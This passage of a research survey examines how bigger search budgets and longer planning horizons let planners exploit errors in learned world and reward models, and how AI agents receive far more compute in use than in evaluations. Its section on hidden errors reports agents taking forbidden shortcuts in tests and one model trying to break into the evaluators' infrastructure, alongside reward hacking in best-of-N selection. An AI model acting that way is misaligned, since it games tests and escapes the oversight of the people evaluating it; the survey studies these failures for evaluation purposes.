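| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 0 of 67 | −0.10 | 45 → 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 0 of 85 | −0.02 | 27 → 34 of 112 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but these reductions had almost no relation to changes in the true cost. JEPA-WM solved seven more Metaworld tasks with the larger search, though this could be chance (p = 0.21). The difference in correlation between PushT and Metaworld could also be chance for JEPA-WM, but it is clear for DINO-WM. The larger search therefore seems to have wasted computation on Metaworld, but it did not cause a steep fall like the one on Wall.

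On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that the same cost ranked successes above failures 94 percent of the time when computed from the actual final camera image, but only 54 percent of the time when computed from DINO-WM's prediction of that image. The known solutions, whose true cost is zero, had an average predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the failing plans that CEM selected, and searching more candidates cannot correct that ranking.

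Jia and colleagues also changed the world model while keeping PushT and its planner fixed, by storing the predictor's weights with fewer bits. Scoring failures made up 22 percent of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80 percent at 6 bits, and 100 percent at 3 bits. For JEPA-WM, they became the majority only at 4 bits. If a developer finds that a larger search helps and then compresses the model to make that search practical, the compression may cause enough scoring failures that the larger search no longer helps.

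A larger search budget can raise success on some tasks while lowering it on others. In another analysis, the world model chose among up to 30 recorded action sequences per Metaworld task. On the tasks where DINO-WM ranked the sequences best, more choices raised success from 47 to 63 percent. On the tasks where it ranked them worst, success fell from 42 to 32 percent. The analysis grouped tasks using the true outcomes, so these opposite trends are expected. But a test that reports only average success for a larger budget could show no change while some tasks get noticeably worse.

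### Where a wider search clearly helps

The best case for more search comes from Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*. They compared a small CEM search (5 rounds of 64 samples, or 320 scored sequences) with the one in the released software (30 rounds of 300, or 9,000). They ran both with a single plan per episode, and also with replanning after each of six steps. These are the success rates for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task:

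| Task | One plan, small search | One plan, large search | Replanning, small search | Replanning, large search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| PushT | 12.5% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 87.5% |

The rise on PushT from 12.5 to 67.4 percent is far larger than any loss Tian and colleagues found. Replanning also helped in every row, but whether it beat a wider search depended on the task. On PointMaze, replanning with small searches beat one large search while scoring 1,920 sequences to the large search's 9,000. On PushT, the large search did better, even in a separate comparison where both methods scored the same number of sequences. There, the large search had 70 successes and replanning had 52.

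Zhang and Li executed all the candidates from the last round of each single-plan search on PushT. That round contained at least one successful candidate in only 26 percent of episodes after the small search, compared with 69 percent after the large one. The gain came from the large search moving the whole group of candidates into a better region. The model's final choice then hardly mattered, because the top-scored candidate and a randomly drawn one both succeeded in 66.7 percent of episodes. A high success rate after a large search is therefore poor evidence that the world model can distinguish good plans from bad ones among the final candidates.

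Wall is one of the tasks that improved. This differs from Tian and colleagues' result partly because Zhang and Li tested only two budgets, 5 rounds and 30, and would have missed a peak in between. The trained weights also matter. Zhang and Li used a DINO-WM that other researchers had trained as a baseline, and with it a single plan on Wall improved from 16.0 to 64.6 percent. Jia and colleagues likewise classed 19 of 25 failures on Wall as search failures. The task and the type of model are apparently not enough to predict what more search will do.

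A planner can need more search even with a perfect world model. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the real simulator and kept the CEM budget the same. Success on a cube-moving task rose only from 66.2 to 76.8 percent, and on a two-room task it fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on the first task and 86 of 87 on the second, none of the candidates in either of the two recorded searches reached the goal. Gao and colleagues didn't try a larger budget. But a planner can hardly choose a plan it never sampled, and a wider search would have no prediction errors to exploit if the predictions were exact.

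### What decides whether harder search helps

A short calculation gives a condition. Suppose a planner has a fixed set of candidates with predicted costs cᵢ and true costs Cᵢ. Like MPPI, it gives each candidate a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(−ηcᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1. At η = 0 all candidates count equally. As η grows, the weight concentrates on the lowest predicted costs, so η measures how hard the planner searches. Increasing η changes each weight at the rate wᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ), where c̄ is the weighted average of the predicted costs. The average true cost, Σ wᵢCᵢ, therefore changes at the rate

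Σ wᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ)Cᵢ = −Cov(c, C).

Searching harder lowers the average true cost exactly when predicted and true costs are positively correlated among the candidates the planner currently favors. Their correlation among candidates it has already discounted does not matter. CEM draws new candidates in every round, so this rule is a guide for CEM but isn't guaranteed to hold.

The calculation is a version of one in *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), which tested it on simulated robots. The planner predicted movements with the actual simulator, so the only errors were in its reward function, which was learned from comparisons between pairs of recordings. In one task, an arm had to open a drawer. With a reward function learned from 500 computer-generated comparisons, a gentle MPPI search opened the drawer in 18 of 20 runs and a hard search in 11. With one learned from 300 comparisons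 by a person, the gentle search succeeded in all 20 runs and the hard search in none. This second reward function still agreed with 97 percent of the person's held-out judgments, the best score of any that Bakshi and Bose trained. On a window-opening task, however, harder search helped with every amount of training data.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of which case would occur. For the drawer, the reward function trained on 500 comparisons had a held-out accuracy of 88 percent, but its correlation with the true reward among the planner's own candidates was 0.07. For a one-legged hopping robot, the correlation was 0.08 on recorded steps but 0.66 among the planner's candidates. The ranking usually got worse in the situations a hard search led to. To learn whether more search is safe, a tester should measure the correlation on candidates from a search as hard as the one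 planned for release.

Harder search can lower a planner's score even when the planner isn't exploiting errors. When the true reward replaced the learned one, harder search still lowered the hopping robot's score from 575 to 396. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and in most runs the robot fell over before the end of the episode.

### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to use more computation on a decision is best-of-N, which generates N candidates, scores them and uses the highest-scoring one. Language models and robot policies both use it. Unlike CEM, best-of-N draws every candidate from the same fixed distribution, so the effect of a larger N is easier to analyze.

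Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rank candidates by their score percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let r(u) be the average true quality of candidates at percentile u. The best of N candidates lies below u only if all N of them do, which has probability uᴺ. The expected true quality of the chosen candidate is therefore

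f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

Raising N shifts weight from candidates below percentile e^(−1/N) to those above it. This threshold is the 90th percentile for N = 10 and the 99.9th for N = 1,000. As N grows, the result therefore depends on a smaller and smaller fraction of candidates, those with the highest scores.

Their main theorem is that f(N) either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. The published version covers any bounded true quality, which is too general. Suppose candidates scoring in the top 10 percent are good and the rest are bad, except that those in the top 0.1 percent but below the top 0.001 percent are also bad. Then the chance of choosing a good candidate is about 10 percent for N = 1, 95 percent for N = 50, 10 percent for N = 10,000 and nearly 100 percent for N = 1,000,000, so f(N) has two turning points. The conclusion holds if true quality changes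 direction at most once as the score rises, which seems a reasonable assumption for many scoring models.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as search increases: it can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. They call the rise and fall reward hacking. It happens only if the highest-scoring candidates are worse than those scoring slightly lower, despite the word "inevitability" in the theorem's title. In their experiments with small language models, some scoring models produced this pattern.

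An invented example shows how late quality can start to fall. Let true quality equal the score percentile, except that the top-scoring 5 percent of candidates are worthless. Then f(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.95ᴺ⁺¹, which is 0.45 for one candidate, 0.62 for four, 0.52 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. If the worthless share is q, quality peaks at about N = 1/√q. With a share of one in a million, quality would improve up to about a thousand candidates, where the planner would choose a worthless one only 0.1 percent of the time. A tester who tried every N up to a thousand would see only improvement, but that would not be evidence about quality at N = 1,000,000.

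Bakshi and Bose found a drop in performance at much smaller numbers of candidates. They generated candidates by adding noise to a robot arm's normal action and used a learned scoring model to pick one. With a scoring model trained on 500 comparisons, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates did worse on two tasks than a single noisy action chosen without scoring. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single action at every number of candidates they tried.

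### Best-of-N in robot policies

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at safety as well as success in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot executed the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to this simulator, either noise of about 10 centimeters in the predicted object positions or an arm that reacted too weakly or too strongly to commands.

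Across all 60 test cases, more candidates still helped a little. With the faulty simulators, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent and lowered the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With an accurate simulator, those shares were 49.8 and 4.5 percent.

In some groups of tasks, though, results got worse as the planner considered more candidates. In the hardest tasks involving a simulated human hand, with the overreacting arm, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, so they show that this can happen, but not how often. The pattern persisted when they increased the number of runs per case from 10 to 18. In the hand group, the average predicted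 score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so this isn't a clear case of predicted scores rising while actual results got worse.

Their most useful measurement separates two kinds of unsafe action. The simulator predicts that some will be unsafe, but the planner chooses them anyway because they make so much progress on the task. Others look safe in the simulator but turn out to be unsafe. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the second kind rose from 17 to 50 decisions with the underreacting arm and from 16 to 42 with the overreacting one. With position noise, Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule to recorded candidates, choosing only among those that looked safe, and the number still rose from 95 to 161. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions that did not count at 5 candidates because none of the five looked safe. The other two increases do not have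 this problem. A filter that rejects every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe would not stop any of the second kind.

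## How much more compute do AI agents get in use than in tests?

An agent built on a large language model also searches. It works on a task in a loop, in which it writes out some reasoning, runs a command or another tool, reads the result and decides what to try next. Its world model is mostly implicit in the network's weights. Testers usually measure its search budget in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

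Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, which keeps costs down and results comparable. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, published several studies of what happens when testers raise that limit. The studies give good figures for how much ability a small budget can hide. They did not measure errors in a world model, so showing that a small budget also hides those errors requires a further argument.

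### Serial and parallel search

An agent can use ten million tokens on one long attempt, exploring, noticing mistakes and correcting them, or the operator can start ten attempts of one million tokens each and use the best result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls the first a serial use of compute and the second a parallel use. Serial use is like giving CEM more iterations, and parallel use is like best-of-N.

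McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of AISI's work on this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, a single attempt with five million tokens was right 42 percent of the time. When they split the same tokens among ten attempts, at least one was right 61 percent of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, splitting raised success only from 67 to 70 percent, and it helped only when the total was at least 23 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

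These figures count a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user still has to pick the right one. That is easy if a program can check the answer and harder otherwise. The research nonprofit METR (2026) cites an earlier finding that majority voting and learned scoring models stop giving better results after several hundred samples.

The better split between parallel attempts and longer ones also depends on the model and the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from parallel attempts, and that the three newest did better with one long attempt on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that more parallel sessions work better as the budget grows. On a packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 82 percent of comparisons,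 and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. A tester who matches only the total number of tokens may therefore test a different search from the one users will run.

### What larger budgets revealed

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts it received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the text grew too long for the model to process, the model summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary, a technique called compaction.

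| Benchmark | Typical published limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

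Where the published limits span a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. This is why it seems to conflict with AISI's summary, which says that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Most of that increase comes before the highest published limits, so a tester who allows 7 or 16 million tokens gets nearly all of what a tester who stops at one million misses.

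On HealthBench, the scores of all six models leveled off within 16,000 tokens, although the models were allowed about 600 times as many. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues add that the setup or the language model grading the answers could also have caused the plateau.

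The effects were clearest in cybersecurity. In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, an agent has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. Agents solved about 8 percent of these tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

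AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used longer tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent with no plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator. But in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance leveled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period studied. These results are consistent if the plateau for recent models on tasks this long lies beyond 100 million tokens.

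AISI also measured how a larger token budget affects the 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. On the narrow cyber tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, the fixed limit in AISI's earlier estimates, to about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models can greatly understate what this year's can do.

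### Longer tasks need more tokens

For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7. Individual tasks varied considerably around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

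AISI roughly estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. The last figure looks too high, because the fitted exponents imply that a 40-hour week should need only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour, or tens or hundreds of millions. The corporate network attack fits the curve better. AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

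Because of this relationship, a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure near the limit may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law implies that a budget 20 times larger would extend the time horizon by a factor of 20 to 70. For the model above, it grew by a factor of six, so many of the longer tasks must have failed for other reasons, at least at 80 percent reliability. A long task can also use many tokens simply because it has many steps, which doesn't show that using more tokens on the same task would improve the result. The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this distinction in its title.

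### Why budgets grow after release

Falling token prices are one reason AI agents get more compute in use than in tests. Anthropic charges less than half as much per token for Claude Mythos 5 as it did for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. These are different models, so this isn't quite an example of one system getting a larger budget, but AISI expects falling token costs to let more users afford larger budgets.

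Testers also divide their money among many tasks, while a user may care about only one. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. A user who spent that sum on one problem could make 355 attempts at it, compared with the tester's five.

Operators can also improve the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its notes. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes ARC Prize as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and 99 percent with a new adapter between the model and the test. The quotation gives no token counts, so the gain may have little to do with a longer search, but it shows how much a system's score can change while its weights stay the same.

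Developers' own tests also vary widely in budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test in which Astra had to train a small language model within five hours, half the original benchmark's limit. In another test, Astra spent 29 hours finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a web browser, then another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. It could use up to 64 subagents, so the test may have involved as many as 2,600 agent-hours.

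OpenAI added an appendix 26 days after publishing the card about dots, which are always-on agents powered by Astra. A dot's run has no fixed end, so it could eventually use more tokens than even the browser test did. But AISI's budget studies did not measure how many tokens users actually use on a task.

A larger budget can also change how an agent works from the start. METR notes that people plan differently for a week of work than for a day, and recommends telling agents their budget. If agents adapt in the same way, they will work differently in a short test than at the start of a long run. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

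Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes reporting performance as a curve over compute and updating developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. The Astra card reports one safety measure this way, showing how well the model resists attempts to talk it into harmful assistance as the attacker makes more attempts. It counts a success only if the model withstands all of them.

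### From hidden abilities to hidden errors

AISI's results show that agents with more tokens solve tasks they would otherwise fail. The gap in compute between tests and use can also hide exploitable errors, but only if the agent chooses by a prediction or score that is sometimes wrong, the longer search reaches cases where it is wrong, and nobody catches the mistake before the agent acts on it.

Most of these tests cannot show whether that happens. In the cyber and software tasks, a program checks the result, so a wrong answer gets no credit even if it looks good to the agent. The curves that McFadyen and colleagues plot also cannot fall, because an attempt counts as a success once it produces a right answer, whatever the agent does next. By that rule, Tian and colleagues' CEM planner would have scored 122 out of 148 on the Wall task, although only 58 of its final plans worked.

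McFadyen and colleagues ran a second analysis of the attempts without feedback, counting only the first or last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved to a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could run code, they kept their correct answers. This is the closest AISI's budget data come to the pattern on the Wall task, but it is only suggestive, since a model that wavers between answers would produce the same result.

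In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI looked for runs where an agent tried a shortcut that was forbidden or outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model tried this in some runs, and The Decoder gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. So agents look for routes to a high score that the testers never intended. But these routes exploit gaps in the test rather than errors in the agent's predictions, and AISI compared the rates across models, not across budgets.

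In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. A simple calculation shows why a larger budget may do the most harm on impossible or very hard tasks. Suppose an agent comes across a false solution, one that looks right but isn't, once per 100 million tokens on average, and stops at the first solution it finds. If it can't find a real solution, it ends with a false one 2.5 percent of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 39 percent of the time with 50 million. If real solutions turn up ten times as often as false ones, the same increase in budget raises real successes from 22 to 91 percent and false ones from 2 to 9 percent, but a curve of verified successes would leave out the false ones.

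The Astra card contains an example closer to a faulty world model. In one test, Astra designed DNA sequences to bind to particular proteins, and the neural network BPNet predicted how well each would bind. OpenAI retired the test partly because it expects it to become harder to tell whether a model is getting better at biology or just reproducing BPNet's mistakes. This is a concern about future models rather than an observed failure, since Astra beat a standard design program on only 11 percent of the tasks.

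The best evidence that a longer search reaches harmful errors therefore still comes from the planners in the previous section. With a small change, AISI's setup could test whether this also happens with language-model agents. Testers would withhold feedback, give separate runs different budgets, and count how often the agent reports success on a wrong final answer.

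## What do longer plans and longer tasks add?

Operators may lengthen the planning horizon so that the planner can find roundabout routes. But a longer horizon also gives the planner far more plans to choose from and makes the prediction for each plan less reliable. A longer task doesn't necessarily have either effect, because a planner can work through it by predicting only a few steps at a time.

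### How fast the number of plans grows

If the Wall robot had only five actions (up, down, left, right and wait), it would have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, possible ten-step plans and 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible twenty-step plans. Tian and colleagues' Wall test scored about 1.3 million candidates. That many distinct plans would be 13 percent of the ten-step plans, but only about one in 70 million of the twenty-step plans. If the world model badly overrated one plan in a billion, it would probably badly overrate none of the ten-step plans, but about 95,000 of the twenty-step plans.

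These counts exaggerate the problem if the model's errors depend only on where the robot is and what it does next. In an open room, every step of a twenty-step plan begins in one of the 761 squares within 19 steps of the robot's start. Testing all five actions in each square would take 3,805 checks and cover every step of all 95 trillion plans. This shortcut is much less reliable for a model like DINO-WM. By the twentieth step, the predictor may be working from a latent state that matches no real position, and its error can depend on the whole sequence of earlier moves, as with most of the adversarial plans on the Cube task.

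### How prediction errors accumulate

A short derivation shows how quickly small errors can add up. Let e be the largest error the world model makes in one step, measured in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. Suppose the robot takes H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each, depending on where it is when it takes the step. The value of a plan is its average total reward.

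Now let a real robot and a simulated one start in the same state and follow the same plan. It is possible to pair up their random outcomes so that, whenever both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. After t steps, the chance that they have separated is therefore at most te. They earn equal rewards while they are together, and their rewards differ by at most 1 per step once they are apart. The expected difference after t steps is thus at most te, and adding this up from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives

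|predicted value − true value| ≤ e(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2.

With e = 0.001, the bound is 0.045 for ten steps, out of a possible total reward of 10. For 100 steps, it is 4.95 out of 100. Making the horizon ten times longer raises the possible error by a factor of 110, from about 0.5 to 5 percent of the possible total reward. The planner can lose up to twice the bound when it compares plans, because it may underrate the best plan and overrate the one it picks.

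This is a finite-horizon version of the simulation lemma, which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) traces to Kearns and Singh (1998). The lemma is usually stated for tasks with no last step. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so distant rewards count for less. Adding up te · γᵗ over all t gives a bound of eγ/(1 − γ)². Here 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon, and the bound again grows roughly with its square. When γ = 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps) and e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100.

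Total variation is a harsh measure for a robot that moves through continuous space. If the model predicts one exact position and is off by a millimeter, the total variation is 1, the same as if it were off by a kilometer. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the predicted outcomes to turn them into the real ones. In their version of the bound, the error in the value is at most a constant times the discounted sum of these distances over the steps. They average each distance over the states the real system reaches by following the policy. A longer plan has more chances to reach states that the recorded trajectories don't cover, where the model's errors may be larger.

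How fast a small position error grows also depends on the physics, so the same one-step accuracy can be ample for one task and useless for another. Suppose each predicted step adds an error of at most d and multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps, the total error is at most d(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹). If L is 1, this bound is 100d after 100 steps. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a ball settling into a bowl, the total never exceeds 10d. If L is 1.1, as it might be for a pencil balanced on its tip, the total can reach about 138,000d after 100 steps.

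### Why a worse model calls for a shorter horizon

Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead than its real goal would require. In their setting, the agent's performance counts rewards with discount factor γ, but the agent plans with a smaller one, γ′. As Arumugam and colleagues restate the result, the loss compared with perfect planning is at most

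(γ − γ′)R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) + 2R/(1 − γ′)² · √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The part before the plus sign is the loss from short-sighted planning, which disappears when γ′ = γ. The rest is the loss from planning with a model built from limited data, which grows as γ′ approaches 1 and shrinks as n grows. The best γ′ is therefore low when there is little data and rises with more data.

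The remaining symbol, |Π|, is the number of policies that could be optimal, depending on how the world works. At γ′ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is only one. A longer horizon adds more policies, and each is another chance for an error in the model to make a bad policy look best. Adding candidates has a similar effect in the optimizer's curse.

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment in small random worlds with ten states and two actions. They built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, using 1,000 datasets of each size. An intermediate γ′ worked best, and the best value rose with the amount of data. The formula is too loose for choosing a horizon. In these worlds, the bound is lowest with no lookahead until the agent has observed every action in every state about 50,000 times. But in the experiment, some lookahead already helped with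 a few dozen short trajectories.

They call the underlying problem planner overfitting, because the planner tailors its behavior to errors in the model, much as a statistical model with too many parameters fits the noise in its data. Their main theorem applies to any restriction on the policies a planner may choose from. The loss is at most the shortfall of the best permitted policy, plus twice the largest error in the model's value for any permitted policy. Permitting more policies never increases the shortfall and never reduces the largest error. Besides shortening the horizon, one can restrict the choice by making the agent plan as if some of its actions will be random, which rules out plans that depend on getting every move right. Planning with random actions worked about as well as shortening the horizon in the same random worlds, and the best amount of randomness fell as the models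 improved.

A developer who tunes the horizon before release looks for the best balance between these two losses for one world model and one set of tasks. If an operator later doubles the horizon to handle harder tasks but keeps the same model, the planner may be able to choose policies with larger errors than any in the test.

### Changing only the horizon

*HaM-World* (2026) contains a direct test of this. It describes a world model for simulated robots with a CEM planner that normally looks six steps ahead and replans after every step. The experiment kept the trained weights fixed and changed only the planning horizon. The figures are returns, meaning the total reward in an episode:

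| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Cartpole's gain at 20 steps is smaller than the usual spread between its training runs, so it may be chance. The collapse on Finger, where a robot finger has to keep an object spinning, is far too large to be chance. A team that tested this system at six steps would have seen no sign of the collapse.

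The paper attributes the losses to accumulating prediction error, and its measurements partly support this. On Finger, the squared error of the predicted latent state rose from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after twenty. The training sequences were eight steps long, so a twenty-step plan relies on much longer predictions than the model was trained to make. But the error after twenty steps was even larger on Reacher, which lost much less. The planner also sampled the same number of plans at every horizon, although a twenty-step plan has more than three times as many actions to get right. Some of the loss could therefore be what Jia and colleagues call a search failure. Running the twenty-step planner with more samples would help separate the two causes.

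Accuracy over a few steps can also mislead developers choosing between models. HaM-World's error was lower than that of TD-MPC2, a competing model, on all four tasks after three steps, but higher on all four after twenty. Each model's error is measured in its own latent space, so the exact points where the errors cross mean little, but HaM-World's error grew much faster.

### Longer trips with the same horizon

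The task can also grow while the horizon stays the same. Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel, mentioned earlier for its finding that one-step accuracy did not predict success on long trips, is an example. For short trips, the goal was the robot's position 25 frames later in a recording, and for long trips 100 frames later. The one-step error is relative to a model that predicts that nothing moves, so lower is better:

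| World model | One-step error | Short trips, 50 steps allowed | Long trips, 50 steps allowed | Long trips, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The early version is the worst predictor but by far the best at long trips. Extra time helped it a great deal but barely helped the other two, because they failed by going too far rather than by running out of time.

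In every case, the planner predicted 25 steps ahead and the robot executed the whole plan before planning again, so accumulating error is not an obvious explanation here. A single plan could not reach many of the distant goals, so the planner had to choose the plan that the model predicted would end closest to the goal. Singh suggests that a more accurate model might push the planner toward extreme moves, but did not test this. The early version also differed from the others in using one past frame as input instead of three, and three models are too few to tell which difference mattered.

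Short-range accuracy still helps. In a separate comparison in *HaM-World*, the model with the lower error over a few steps picked the best of 64 candidate plans 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for TD-MPC2. But Singh's results are a good reason to test a planner on tasks as long as those it will be given in use, even if nobody intends to change its horizon.

### What replanning can correct

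A bad prediction about step 20 can lead to a bad first step even if the planner replans after every step, because it chooses the first action of each plan based on where the whole plan is supposed to lead. *HaM-World* argues that long predictions don't need to be accurate with this kind of replanning, since the robot never executes the later steps of a plan. Replanning did raise success in the experiments by Zhang and Li described earlier, but the losses in the HaM-World experiment occurred despite replanning at every step.

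Replanning helps most when the robot can recover from mistakes without losing much reward. Suppose the robot makes a wrong move with probability at most e at each step, and loses at most c in reward each time before it is back on course. Over a task of H steps, the expected loss is at most ecH. With e = 0.001, c = 3 and H = 100, that is 0.3, much less than the 4.95 in the earlier bound. But if a wrong move ends the task, as when the robot drives off a ledge, a mistake at step t loses the rewards of the remaining H − t steps, and the bound is again eH(H − 1)/2, or 4.95. So replanning makes the possible loss grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square, but only if the robot can recover.

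A wrong prediction can also persist after replanning because the planner uses the same world model each time. If the model wrongly includes a gap in a wall, a robot will drive to the wall, observe that it has not got through, and plan to drive through again. To stop repeating this, it needs a model that changes in response to the failure or a rule that makes it try something else.

A planner can also shorten its horizon where its model is less reliable. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a learning agent in a four-room maze, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed horizon failed. When the agent learned where the model's predictions went wrong and relied on shorter predictions there, it did better than with a fixed horizon or no model. But the agent needs experience in the fourth room to learn this, and a test confined to the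 other three would make a long horizon look safe everywhere.

### How long agents work in use

Tasks get longer after release, at least for coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works on a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of these times rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so the increase was in a small minority of uses.

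The rise was smooth and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work. This possibility matters here because a model would then get longer tasks after its release without any change to its weights. The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February. Turn length is also a crude measure, because a faster model finishes the same task sooner. A language-model agent has no fixed planning horizon, so these figures describe task length, not how far ahead the agent predicts.

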